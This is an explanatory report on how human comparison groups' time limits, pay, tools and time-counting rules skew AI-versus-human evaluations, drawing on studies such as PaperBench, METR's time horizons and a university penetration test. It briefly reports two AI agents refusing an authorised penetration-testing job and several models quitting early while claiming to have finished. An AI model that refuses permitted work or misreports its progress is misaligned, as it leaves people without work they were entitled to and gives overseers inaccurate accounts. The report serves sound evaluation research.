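# Time limits and working conditions for human participants in AI comparisons

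## What human comparison groups are for and which conditions they work under

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do often rest on a comparison with people. For example, a company reports that its model outscores biologists, or a government institute reports that novices write better laboratory protocols with a chatbot than without one. The people whose results serve as the standard, either for an AI system or for other people who have its help, are the human comparison group. Researchers recruit the group, set a task, fix the rules and record how well or how fast people do it. Someone with two hours, no search engine and a flat fee will probably perform differently than they would with two weeks, a full set of tools and a bonus for success. That difference changes the verdict on the AI system, even though the system is the same.

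### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest use of a human comparison group is to give people and an AI system the same task and see who does better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for the design of machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and set them eight open-ended problems in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. Such participants, known as baseliners, are paid to attempt a task so that researchers can compare an AI system's result with a human one. The baseliners and the 20 AI models described their experiments in words rather than code, and a separate AI coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran them on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem and worked out how much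 computing each side needed to reach the same score. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Using the best human attempt instead of the average made the human result fairly hard to beat.

Other studies measure uplift, the improvement in people's results that comes from having AI help. Researchers randomly assign participants either to an arm that may use the AI or to a control arm that works without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 participants who could use leading AI models as well as the internet,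 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists in uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and they call "uplift" a misnomer because it suggests that AI assistance always improves performance. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools (METR, 2026). METR thinks programmers probably gain more from newer tools, though its follow-up trial gave only weak evidence of how much.

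Human working time can also measure how hard a task is, with no contest or helper involved. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of about 170 tasks, which ranged from a second's work to 30 hours, and estimated the times for the rest. They then had AI models try the same tasks. Task length is the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs for a task. By fitting a curve of success against task length, they found each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For o3, a leading OpenAI model of spring 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

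The 110 minutes in o3's time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 could work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The conditions a study has to set

Anyone designing one of these studies has to decide, at a minimum, how many hours participants get, how that time is counted, which tools they may use, what they should already know, whether they work alone, and how much they are paid. These conditions were quite different in the three examples.

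| Condition | Jaffe and Sherburn | Hong and colleagues | Kwa and colleagues, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours on the clock, whichever ran out first | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to eight paid hours per task |
| How time counts | Time the processor was busy, and clock time | Scheduled sessions over eight weeks | Duration of each attempt; only successes set the task length |
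| Tools | The AI coding agent; no AI for designing or interpreting experiments | A full laboratory and the internet; AI for one arm only | The same environment as the AI agents; AI tools barred on most tasks |
| Prior knowledge | Research experience in the field, plus 4–16 hours of paid reading | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice | About five years' experience on average, but no familiarity with the particular project |
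| Company | One expert and the coding agent | Alone, with email and messaging blocked | One baseliner per attempt |
| Pay | Salary, costed at $119 an hour | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others |

A time budget is the most working time a participant or an AI system is allowed on a task. If it is too tight, some who would have succeeded with more time will fail. Comparisons that allow equal hours can also involve very unequal spending. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a comparison at equal cost would have let the model do far more.

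A time limit can apply to active time, which is time spent working on the task, or to elapsed time, which is clock or calendar time from start to finish, including breaks and waiting. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered at most 156 hours of active time within eight weeks of elapsed time. Kwa and colleagues count a month of full-time work as 167 hours, so one could describe the same trial as lasting two months or as slightly less than one month's work. A limit on elapsed time that runs through the night also disadvantages people relative to machines, because people sleep. Active time can be hard to measure too. Some programmers told METR that they struggled to report their hours on a task, since they often did something unrelated while an AI agent worked.

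Tools change what a person can achieve in the time available, and they may make it unclear what the study is testing. If people in a control arm quietly use a chatbot, for instance, the measured benefit of AI shrinks. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet-only arm admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Prior knowledge can greatly affect how fast people work. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real problems from their organisation's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. Both groups were skilled, so the word "expert" in a study's summary is not enough to establish how long a task should take.

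People working together can divide a job and catch each other's mistakes, so a person working alone may set a lower baseline than a team would. In a trial of AI help, contact between participants also creates a problem, because people in the control arm can pick up AI-derived advice from friends in the other arm. Paskov and colleagues heard that this risk is greatest in close groups such as classrooms and laboratories.

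Pay affects who takes part as well as how hard they try. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between its two trials of programmers. Programmers who expected the most from AI were already unwilling to do half their work without it, and METR thinks the cut probably made this problem worse. Some didn't take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Both would make the measured benefit of AI smaller than the real one.

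### How one condition can bias the comparisons differently

A flaw such as too short a time limit can make AI look better in some comparisons and worse in others, so readers can't correct for it even roughly.

A short time limit usually favours an AI system over the people it is compared with. AI agents tend to finish quickly when they finish at all, so the limit mostly stops people who were still making progress. Part of the AI's apparent strength is therefore speed, which might not matter to someone who has a month for the job.

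In a trial of AI help, the same limit can make the help look useless. If a test is so hard or so short that hardly anyone in either arm finishes, both arms score close to zero, which hides differences between them. This is called a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. Completion was so rare that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

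The final result is poor evidence that the AI's help was worthless, because there were signs of a benefit at earlier stages. The arm with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest longer study periods as one remedy. But a few more weeks might not have produced a clear gap in the final result, since the AI models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use, and more time may not fix that.

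A short time limit can make AI look too good in a contest with humans but too weak when human time is the measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues average the times of successful attempts only. If a limit removes the slow successes, the average is too low, the task appears easier than it is, and a model that solves it gets a shorter time horizon than it should. They acknowledge a closely related bias in their own figures. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimated task lengths, most of all for long tasks, and so understates what the models can do.

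Letting people use AI tools tends to make the AI under test look weaker in every comparison. It raises the human score in a contest, narrows the gap between the arms of a trial if the control arm also has the tools, and shortens the human times that set task length. People with less prior knowledge do worse and take longer, so choosing them makes an AI system look better in a contest and lengthens its measured horizon. The effect on uplift is harder to predict. Beginners have the most to learn from an AI system, but one specialist told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift from people who have never used one, because they do not know how to use it.

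### How developers and governments use the results

Much of this evidence informs decisions about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic checks new Claude models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that its safety policy treats as needing particular attention. In a 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, it judged with some uncertainty that the model would give limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

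The human evidence for such judgements can be limited. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed no uplift trials for the other six developers it examined.

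The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, relies on all three kinds of comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with people who hold doctorates or have equivalent professional experience. These experts averaged 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and the leading models have far surpassed the biologists. A Transformer news report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is a much smaller job than carrying out the laboratory work, which helps explain why this finding differs from the null result of Hong and colleagues.

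AISI measures the hacking ability of AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then an older model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also set a fairly low limit on how much text each model could read and write during a task (its token budget), so the results understate what the models can do. AISI tracks these figures to help governments prepare for more capable systems.

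Legislators have also begun to require safety testing. Paskov and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. But a report can meet a legal requirement without giving readers enough information to judge the evaluation. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports on uplift studies often omit the most basic conditions: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" A proposed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), would have developers state how many people took part, their expertise, the resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

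## How session length decides who comes out ahead

A short time limit usually favours an AI system, and a longer one can reverse the result. AI agents often produce something within minutes and then level off, whereas people have to read and think first but tend to keep improving for longer.

### Fixed hours or a fixed target

A fixed-time design gives everyone the same number of hours and compares their scores. A target design sets a score and compares how long people take to reach it. Kwa and colleagues used both designs for the human results behind their time horizons.

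Their fixed-time tasks were seven problems from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. Baseliners had eight hours for each problem and were told to score as high as they could, with no target score. In one problem, they had to make a script that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Most of the other longer tasks had a target score. In one of these, they had to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

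The RE-Bench tasks are open-ended, so they have no natural completion time. Kwa and colleagues assigned all seven tasks a length of eight hours and counted an AI attempt as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Session length therefore determined both the score an AI system had to reach and the task length it got credit for. With four-hour sessions, the AI systems would have had an easier score to match, but each success would have counted as success on a four-hour task.

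A final score after eight hours doesn't show whether someone reached it in the first hour or the last. Studies that instead record the time taken to reach a target don't show how much further people could have gone, and they have no completion time for anyone who gives up first.

### A constructed example

Suppose an AI system's score after t hours is 0.5(1 − e^(−t)) and a person's is 0.9(1 − e^(−t/10)). Over time, the AI's score approaches 0.5 and the person's approaches 0.9. The AI gets 63% of the way to its limit in one hour, but the person needs ten hours to get that far towards theirs.

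| Session length | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 hours | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Three research teams could test the same AI against the same person at these three session lengths and report that the AI is far ahead, that it matches people, and that it is far behind. Each report would be correct for the session length that team used.

A target design has a similar problem, because the choice of target decides who comes out ahead. If the target is 0.4, the AI needs 1.6 hours and the person needs 5.9, so the AI wins. If the target is 0.6, the person wins after 11 hours because the AI never reaches it.

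Session length matters less when the person's and the AI's scores have both leveled off. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes each person and each AI agent by a curve that relates spending to score. A single figure is enough if extra spending hardly changes the score, but if the score keeps rising, a fair measure has to take the spending into account. In the constructed example, the AI's curve is flat by the eighth hour but the person's is still rising, so the tie at eight hours is a poor guide to later results.

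### Research tasks that take days

Real results can follow the same pattern. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the findings of 20 recent machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. For each paper, they worked with one of its authors to write a detailed marking scheme, and they scored each attempt by the weighted share of the requirements it met.

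For their human baseline, Starace and colleagues chose four of the papers and recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Each paper got three independent attempts, by people who felt confident about replicating it. The participants worked part-time within a four-week window and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best attempt at each paper continue.

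They compared these people with a 36-hour run of o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. The model led at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for long enough, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The 48 hours include both the active time participants recorded on a timesheet and the time their computer spent running experiments unattended, for instance overnight. The human score is the best of three attempts, whereas o1's is an average over repeated runs, so the gap looks larger than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

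More time alone would not have helped o1 much. Agents in the main test had up to 12 hours, but most models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and rewrote the instructions to encourage work in small steps. Across all 20 papers, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised it only to 26.0%. A study that allows both sides 12 hours may therefore be comparing 12 hours of human work with one or two hours of useful work by the AI.

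These AI scores are now old. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that its own agent system scored 61% on one of the 20 papers. This result is not directly comparable with a human average over three papers, but it is reason enough not to assume that people still lead after 48 hours.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's more recent test of experiment design, at least two experts attempted each problem, with the same limits on processor and clock time as the models. The experts were paid to read beforehand, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. Everyone had to use the whole processor budget if the clock allowed, so a model could not lose simply by stopping early.

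The strongest experts spent their first experiment measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. This takes time at the start and helps only if the session is long enough. The models were worse at judging which results were meaningful, but newer models keep improving their results for longer than older ones did. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, improved its result after the first 30 of the 40 processor hours in 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Anthropic's more recent Fable 5.1.

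Jaffe and Sherburn's efficiency measure combines the two designs by giving both sides the same budget and using the lower of their final scores as the target. The resulting ratio depends heavily on the budget. In the constructed example, with hours in place of computing, the AI would be about five times as efficient as the person in a two-hour session and about a fifth as efficient in a 40-hour one. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the ratio holds only for a given computing budget, set of tasks, coding agent and level of human skill.

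Comparing final scores directly, without accounting for how much computing each side used, shows much slower progress than comparing efficiency. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. A likely reason is that score curves flatten near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in speed. In the constructed example, the person reaches 0.80 after 22 hours but needs 38 hours to reach 0.88, so a 10% better score takes over 70% more time.

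### Ten hours on a live network

In a penetration test, security professionals attack an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Lin, Jones and colleagues, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, had ten professionals and several AI agents test the computer science networks of a large university (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). The networks were in everyday use and contained about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices).

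The professionals had access for four days. The researchers asked them to work for at least 10 hours and paid each a flat $2,000. All the agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals. The researchers tested two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents. One version was built on GPT-5, and the other mixed several models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

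Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity, and the total score was the sum of those points. A participant who kept making valid findings could therefore keep gaining points until time ran out.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
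| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional 5 | 7 | 100% | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional 3 | 7 | 100% | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 | 100% | 53.0 |
| 9 | Professional 9 | 6 | 83% | 48.0 |
| 10 | Professional 10 | 6 | 100% | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12 | Professional 6 | 4 | 75% | 26.4 |
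| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing: two refused the job and one stalled while exploring the network.

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The professional who finished ahead of it had done significant reconnaissance from outside the network before receiving the official machine, so some of that lead may come from time the others did not have. The human time budget is also unclear, because Lin and colleagues describe it as at least 10 hours in one place and up to 10 hours in another.

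The human participants submitted findings throughout their allotted time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, an agent from an earlier hacking benchmark, stopped in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept going because its software doesn't let the supervising model end the work. When the model stops, the software summarises the progress, clears the model's working memory and starts a new session. Of the three agents in the table that ran on GPT-5 alone, the one that could use the full ten hours scored highest. That agent, ARTEMIS, also had sub-agents and a step for checking findings, so its higher score can't be attributed to running time alone.

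Active time did not predict success among the human participants. Lin and colleagues measured it by typing activity, and some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results.

Lin and colleagues point out that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so theirs was unusually short. More time could have helped either side. The professionals were still finding weaknesses late in the test, and the best of them were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one weakness to get deeper into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report a problem and move on. On one group of machines, it reported minor faults but missed a flaw that 80% of the professionals found and that gave full remote control. It struggled partly because the flaw involved a graphical interface. Given strong enough hints, it found the flaw within a two-hour limit, so its main difficulty was noticing the opportunity.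 A longer test might have given ARTEMIS more chances to notice it, but ARTEMIS could also have spent the extra days collecting minor faults.

A two-week test would probably have favoured the strongest professionals over these agents. But the evidence for any ranking is weak, because only ten people took part and about five points separated second and third place. The models are also more than a year old. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the results show little about how either side would perform against active defenders.

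### Why equal hours are not equal resources

Counting ten hours for each side understates how much work ARTEMIS did, because it ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, and 2.8 on average. If that average held throughout, its sub-agents did about 28 hours of work in those ten hours. When a scan showed something interesting, ARTEMIS could immediately send a sub-agent to investigate, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable directory server, carried on with something else and never returned to it.

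Costs were also unequal, but in the opposite direction. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version about $59. One professional's $2,000 fee would have paid for about 11 ten-hour runs of the cheaper version or three of the more expensive one.

Running more copies can help in two ways. The first is by making more attempts. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, ten copies running in parallel have an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, with no increase in elapsed time. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to work out which copy succeeded, which can take a lot of effort when almost half of the reported findings are wrong, as with the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS.

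The second way is to divide up the work. This suits a job like searching 8,000 hosts, since one agent can examine a machine without waiting for news about another. It suits research less well, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round. In their study, people and models ran one experiment at a time, so the results show how well each uses a sequence of experiments, not what a company could gain by running thousands of copies of a model.

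In the constructed example, if copies make the AI ten times as fast but leave its ceiling at 0.5, the person still overtakes it after about eight hours. If keeping the best of many attempts raises the ceiling to 0.7, the person needs about 15 hours to overtake it.

A model can also do more within the same hours by thinking more. Jaffe and Sherburn's processor budget did not include the time or text that a model used for planning. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% higher total cost. The uncertainty range is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no true effect on efficiency.

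People can also make several attempts, though theirs cost more. Starace and colleagues used the best of three human attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two, but averaged six runs for each model on most problems. Both studies gave only the human side the benefit of extra attempts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, one expert's attempt cost on average as much as about 32 runs of Opus 5.5, and the best of those runs would very likely have scored higher than the average run.

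One remedy is to compare what each side achieves for the same money. METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon for problems where the aim is to keep improving a score. The Decoder describes it as a way to calculate when AI agents become more expensive than humans, so the crossing point is in dollars instead of hours. METR applied it to NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. The horizons for individual AI models reached only the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project overall. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and their developers have both since released stronger ones.

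## How time is counted, paid for and cut short

A baseliner's recorded time depends on when the clock starts and stops, how the study pays people, and what the researchers do with failed attempts. These choices are easiest to examine in the human times behind METR's time horizons. For tasks over a minute, most of these times come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR recorded the screens and voices of HCAST baseliners to prevent cheating.

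### What a recorded hour contains

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of these recordings to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another).

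Counting the time spent reading instructions inflates the recorded times of short tasks the most, because reading time doesn't grow much with the work. If the instructions take five minutes to read, a task with five minutes of real work is recorded as ten minutes, twice what it should be. A task with four hours of work is recorded as only 2% too long. Time spent looking things up probably does grow with the task, and programmers look things up in their ordinary jobs too, so there is a better case for counting it.

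The usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds to each time, which is too much for tasks of under a minute, some of which take less than two seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore had METR's own staff do these tasks in a purpose-built web application, with a clock that started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer. Unlike the times for longer tasks, these times leave out most of the reading.

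Human time is also a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

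Reading time could be part of the reason, but only if it varies between tasks. If every task included the same five minutes of reading, recorded times of 6 and 15 minutes would mean 1 and 10 minutes of work, and difficulty should rise unusually fast in this range. If one ten-minute task is mostly reading and another is mostly work, recorded time predicts difficulty less well and the curve flattens. Reading took between 25% and 75% of the time in the recordings, which suggests that it does vary a lot.

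### Hours of work and hours on the calendar

METR measured time while people were at their desks, but some of the most striking comparisons between people and AI use elapsed time for the people, which can be hundreds of times longer than the time they spent working.

The security company Dreadnode runs a website called Crucible, where anyone can try to hack AI systems in capture-the-flag challenges, which are solved by finding a hidden piece of text. For *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had AI models attempt 70 of these challenges and compared their times with those of the site's users. They concluded that AI solves in minutes what typically takes people hours or days, and that it is more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges.

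| Challenge | People who tried | People who solved it | Average human time | AI time, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brig1 | 90 | 5 | 2,439.9 hours | Never solved |
| brig2 | 39 | 2 | 2,099.3 hours | Never solved |
| turtle | 69 | 4 | 1,296.5 hours | 0.3–18.4 minutes |
| bear4 | 180 | 148 | 41.6 hours | 0.4–1.4 minutes |
| pieceofcake | 10 | 9 | 0.5 hours | 0.4–3.7 minutes |

If the figure for brig1 were active time, the five people who solved it would have averaged more than 14 months of full-time work on a single puzzle. An elapsed time of 102 days between a first try and a solution is much easier to believe. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same website by an overlapping team, measured elapsed time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. Someone who tried a challenge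 one evening, forgot about it and solved it three months later would have a time of about 2,200 hours.

A few such people can make the average time much longer than the typical time. If nine people solve a challenge in 20 minutes and a tenth person returns to solve it after 90 days, the average is 216 hours and the median is 20 minutes. This seems to have happened on Crucible, where Mulla and colleagues found averages of up to 1,946 hours for individual challenges but a median of 22 minutes for successful users overall.

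The choice of average can reverse a comparison. On one challenge, people who worked by hand averaged 321 hours and people who used automated scripts averaged 0.6 hours, so the scripts look about 500 times faster. But Mulla and colleagues give typical times for the same challenge, apparently medians, of 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with scripts.

Mulla and colleagues defend elapsed time because it includes thinking away from the keyboard, which the website's logs can't show. This is an advantage over adding up only the minutes between submissions, which would miss some of the work. But elapsed time also includes sleep, holidays and loss of interest, and it leaves out any reading before the first submission.

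An AI agent works without breaks, so its active and elapsed times are nearly the same. Its times on Crucible are flawed in a different way, because they cover only successful runs. Three models solved turtle, each in one run out of ten, and their times leave out the other nine runs. The agents were probably faster than people, since most of their times are well under 22 minutes, but the factor of 5,000 mostly reflects time people spent away from the task.

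### What METR's payment scheme rewarded

According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, METR paid its HCAST baseliners $50–100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

For a person paid $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus is $160 for success and another $320 for speed.

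| What the person does | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 1 hour | $80 | $80 |
| Works for 8 hours and fails | $640 | $80 |
| Succeeds in 8 hours | $800 | $100 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours, but someone else is faster | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 2 hours and is the fastest | $640 | $320 |

Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards people for taking longer, in a study meant to measure how long they take. Witkin argues that the average baseliner was still better off going slowly, because only one person per task could win the speed bonus. In the example, someone with no hope of being fastest earns $320 more by taking eight hours instead of four. But the quicker person earns more per hour and has four hours left for other paid work. Stretching out a task makes sense only for people who have no better use for the time. Some baseliners may have been in that position, since they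 attempted only about four tasks each on average. On the other hand, METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and recorded at least their screens, so any stalling would have been recorded.

Kwa and colleagues were more worried about people stopping too soon. They acknowledge that the scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Suppose the person on $80 an hour has worked for one hour and sees a 10% chance of succeeding in the next seven. The expected bonus for carrying on is $16, or about $2 an hour. For a new four-hour task with a 70% chance of success, the expected bonus is $28 an hour. Guessing makes sense for the same reason, because a correct guess earns the bonus immediately and a wrong one ends the attempt, freeing the person for the next task.

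Hourly pay may have lengthened the times of people who were going to succeed anyway. Early quitting lowered the average by removing people who would have succeeded slowly, and lucky guesses lowered it further because they counted as very fast successes. Witkin is certain that the recorded times are too long, but the payment scheme isn't enough to show that. The reading time on short tasks and the slowness of contractors on code they had never seen are better evidence.

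Pay can also distort self-reported times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no baseliner ever completed. The contributor had to recruit and manage a tester for it, and METR's estimate of the task's length relied mainly on the hours the tester reported. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if that number was higher. The contributor distrusts this arrangement, though he or she believes the tester was honest.

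### Why METR left out failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts at HCAST tasks, out of about 460. The rest included failures and some attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On tasks of under a minute, where people had little time to get bored, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

The researchers left out failures for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time, separately for each task, would have required many more attempts than they could easily collect. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models, which seemed to make up a substantial fraction. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption.

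The second reason is less convincing for people who gave up, because AI models give up too. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and attributed 16 of the failures to abandoning the task prematurely. Those runs counted against o1, whereas the calculation of task length left out people who gave up. However, people had a reason to quit that o1 did not, because they could earn more elsewhere.

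In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors acknowledged that survival analysis would give longer task times. This method, also used in medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends, treats an attempt that fails after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so leaving out failures has little effect on the estimated pace of progress.

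Survival analysis would not fully solve the problem, because in its usual form it assumes that people who stop would otherwise have done about as well as those who kept going. Someone who quits because they are stuck would probably have taken longer. Someone without the necessary expertise might never have finished, and that failure would reflect recruitment more than the difficulty of the task.

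### What an eight-hour cap does to long tasks

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The HCAST contributor gives an example of how such a limit affects average times when only successes count. In the example, one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time equally likely, and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, again with every time equally likely. With a cut-off at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so both average about 4.5 hours. Only the completion rates show the difference, with 78% of people finishing the first task and 7% finishing the second.

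Real completion times cluster more than this, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, approximates them better. This example assumes that the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.78, so about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of 2.2 of the median. It also assumes that everyone keeps working until they succeed or reach eight hours.

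For a task with a true median of m hours, let z = ln(8/m)/0.78. The share of people who finish is Φ(z), the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. The geometric mean of the successful times, the average METR uses, is m × exp(−0.78 × φ(z)/Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

| True median | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
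| 6 hours | 64% | 3.8 hours |
| 12 hours | 30% | 4.9 hours |
| 24 hours | 8% | 5.6 hours |
| 48 hours | 1% | 6.1 hours |

The recorded length cannot exceed eight hours, however long the task is. For the six-hour task, it is also well below the true median, even though most people finish. If a model progresses from six-hour to 24-hour tasks, the true length of the tasks it can do quadruples, but the recorded length rises by only 47%.

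The median time a task takes can be estimated from the share of people who finish within the limit. If the spread is 0.78 and only 8% of people finish within eight hours, the median must be about 24 hours. But researchers can't estimate that share well from a handful of attempts. If three people try the 24-hour task, there is a 78% chance that none of them finishes, and the researchers then have to estimate its length some other way. If someone does finish, the task is recorded as taking less than eight hours and appears to have been properly measured.

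The real data show signs of the same problem. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead them to underestimate how quickly models improve.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10–15%. This is a milder change than the one in the example because it affects only tasks rated at more than eight hours, whereas a cap on working time also shortens the recorded times for tasks of four or six hours.

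### The human group's own horizon

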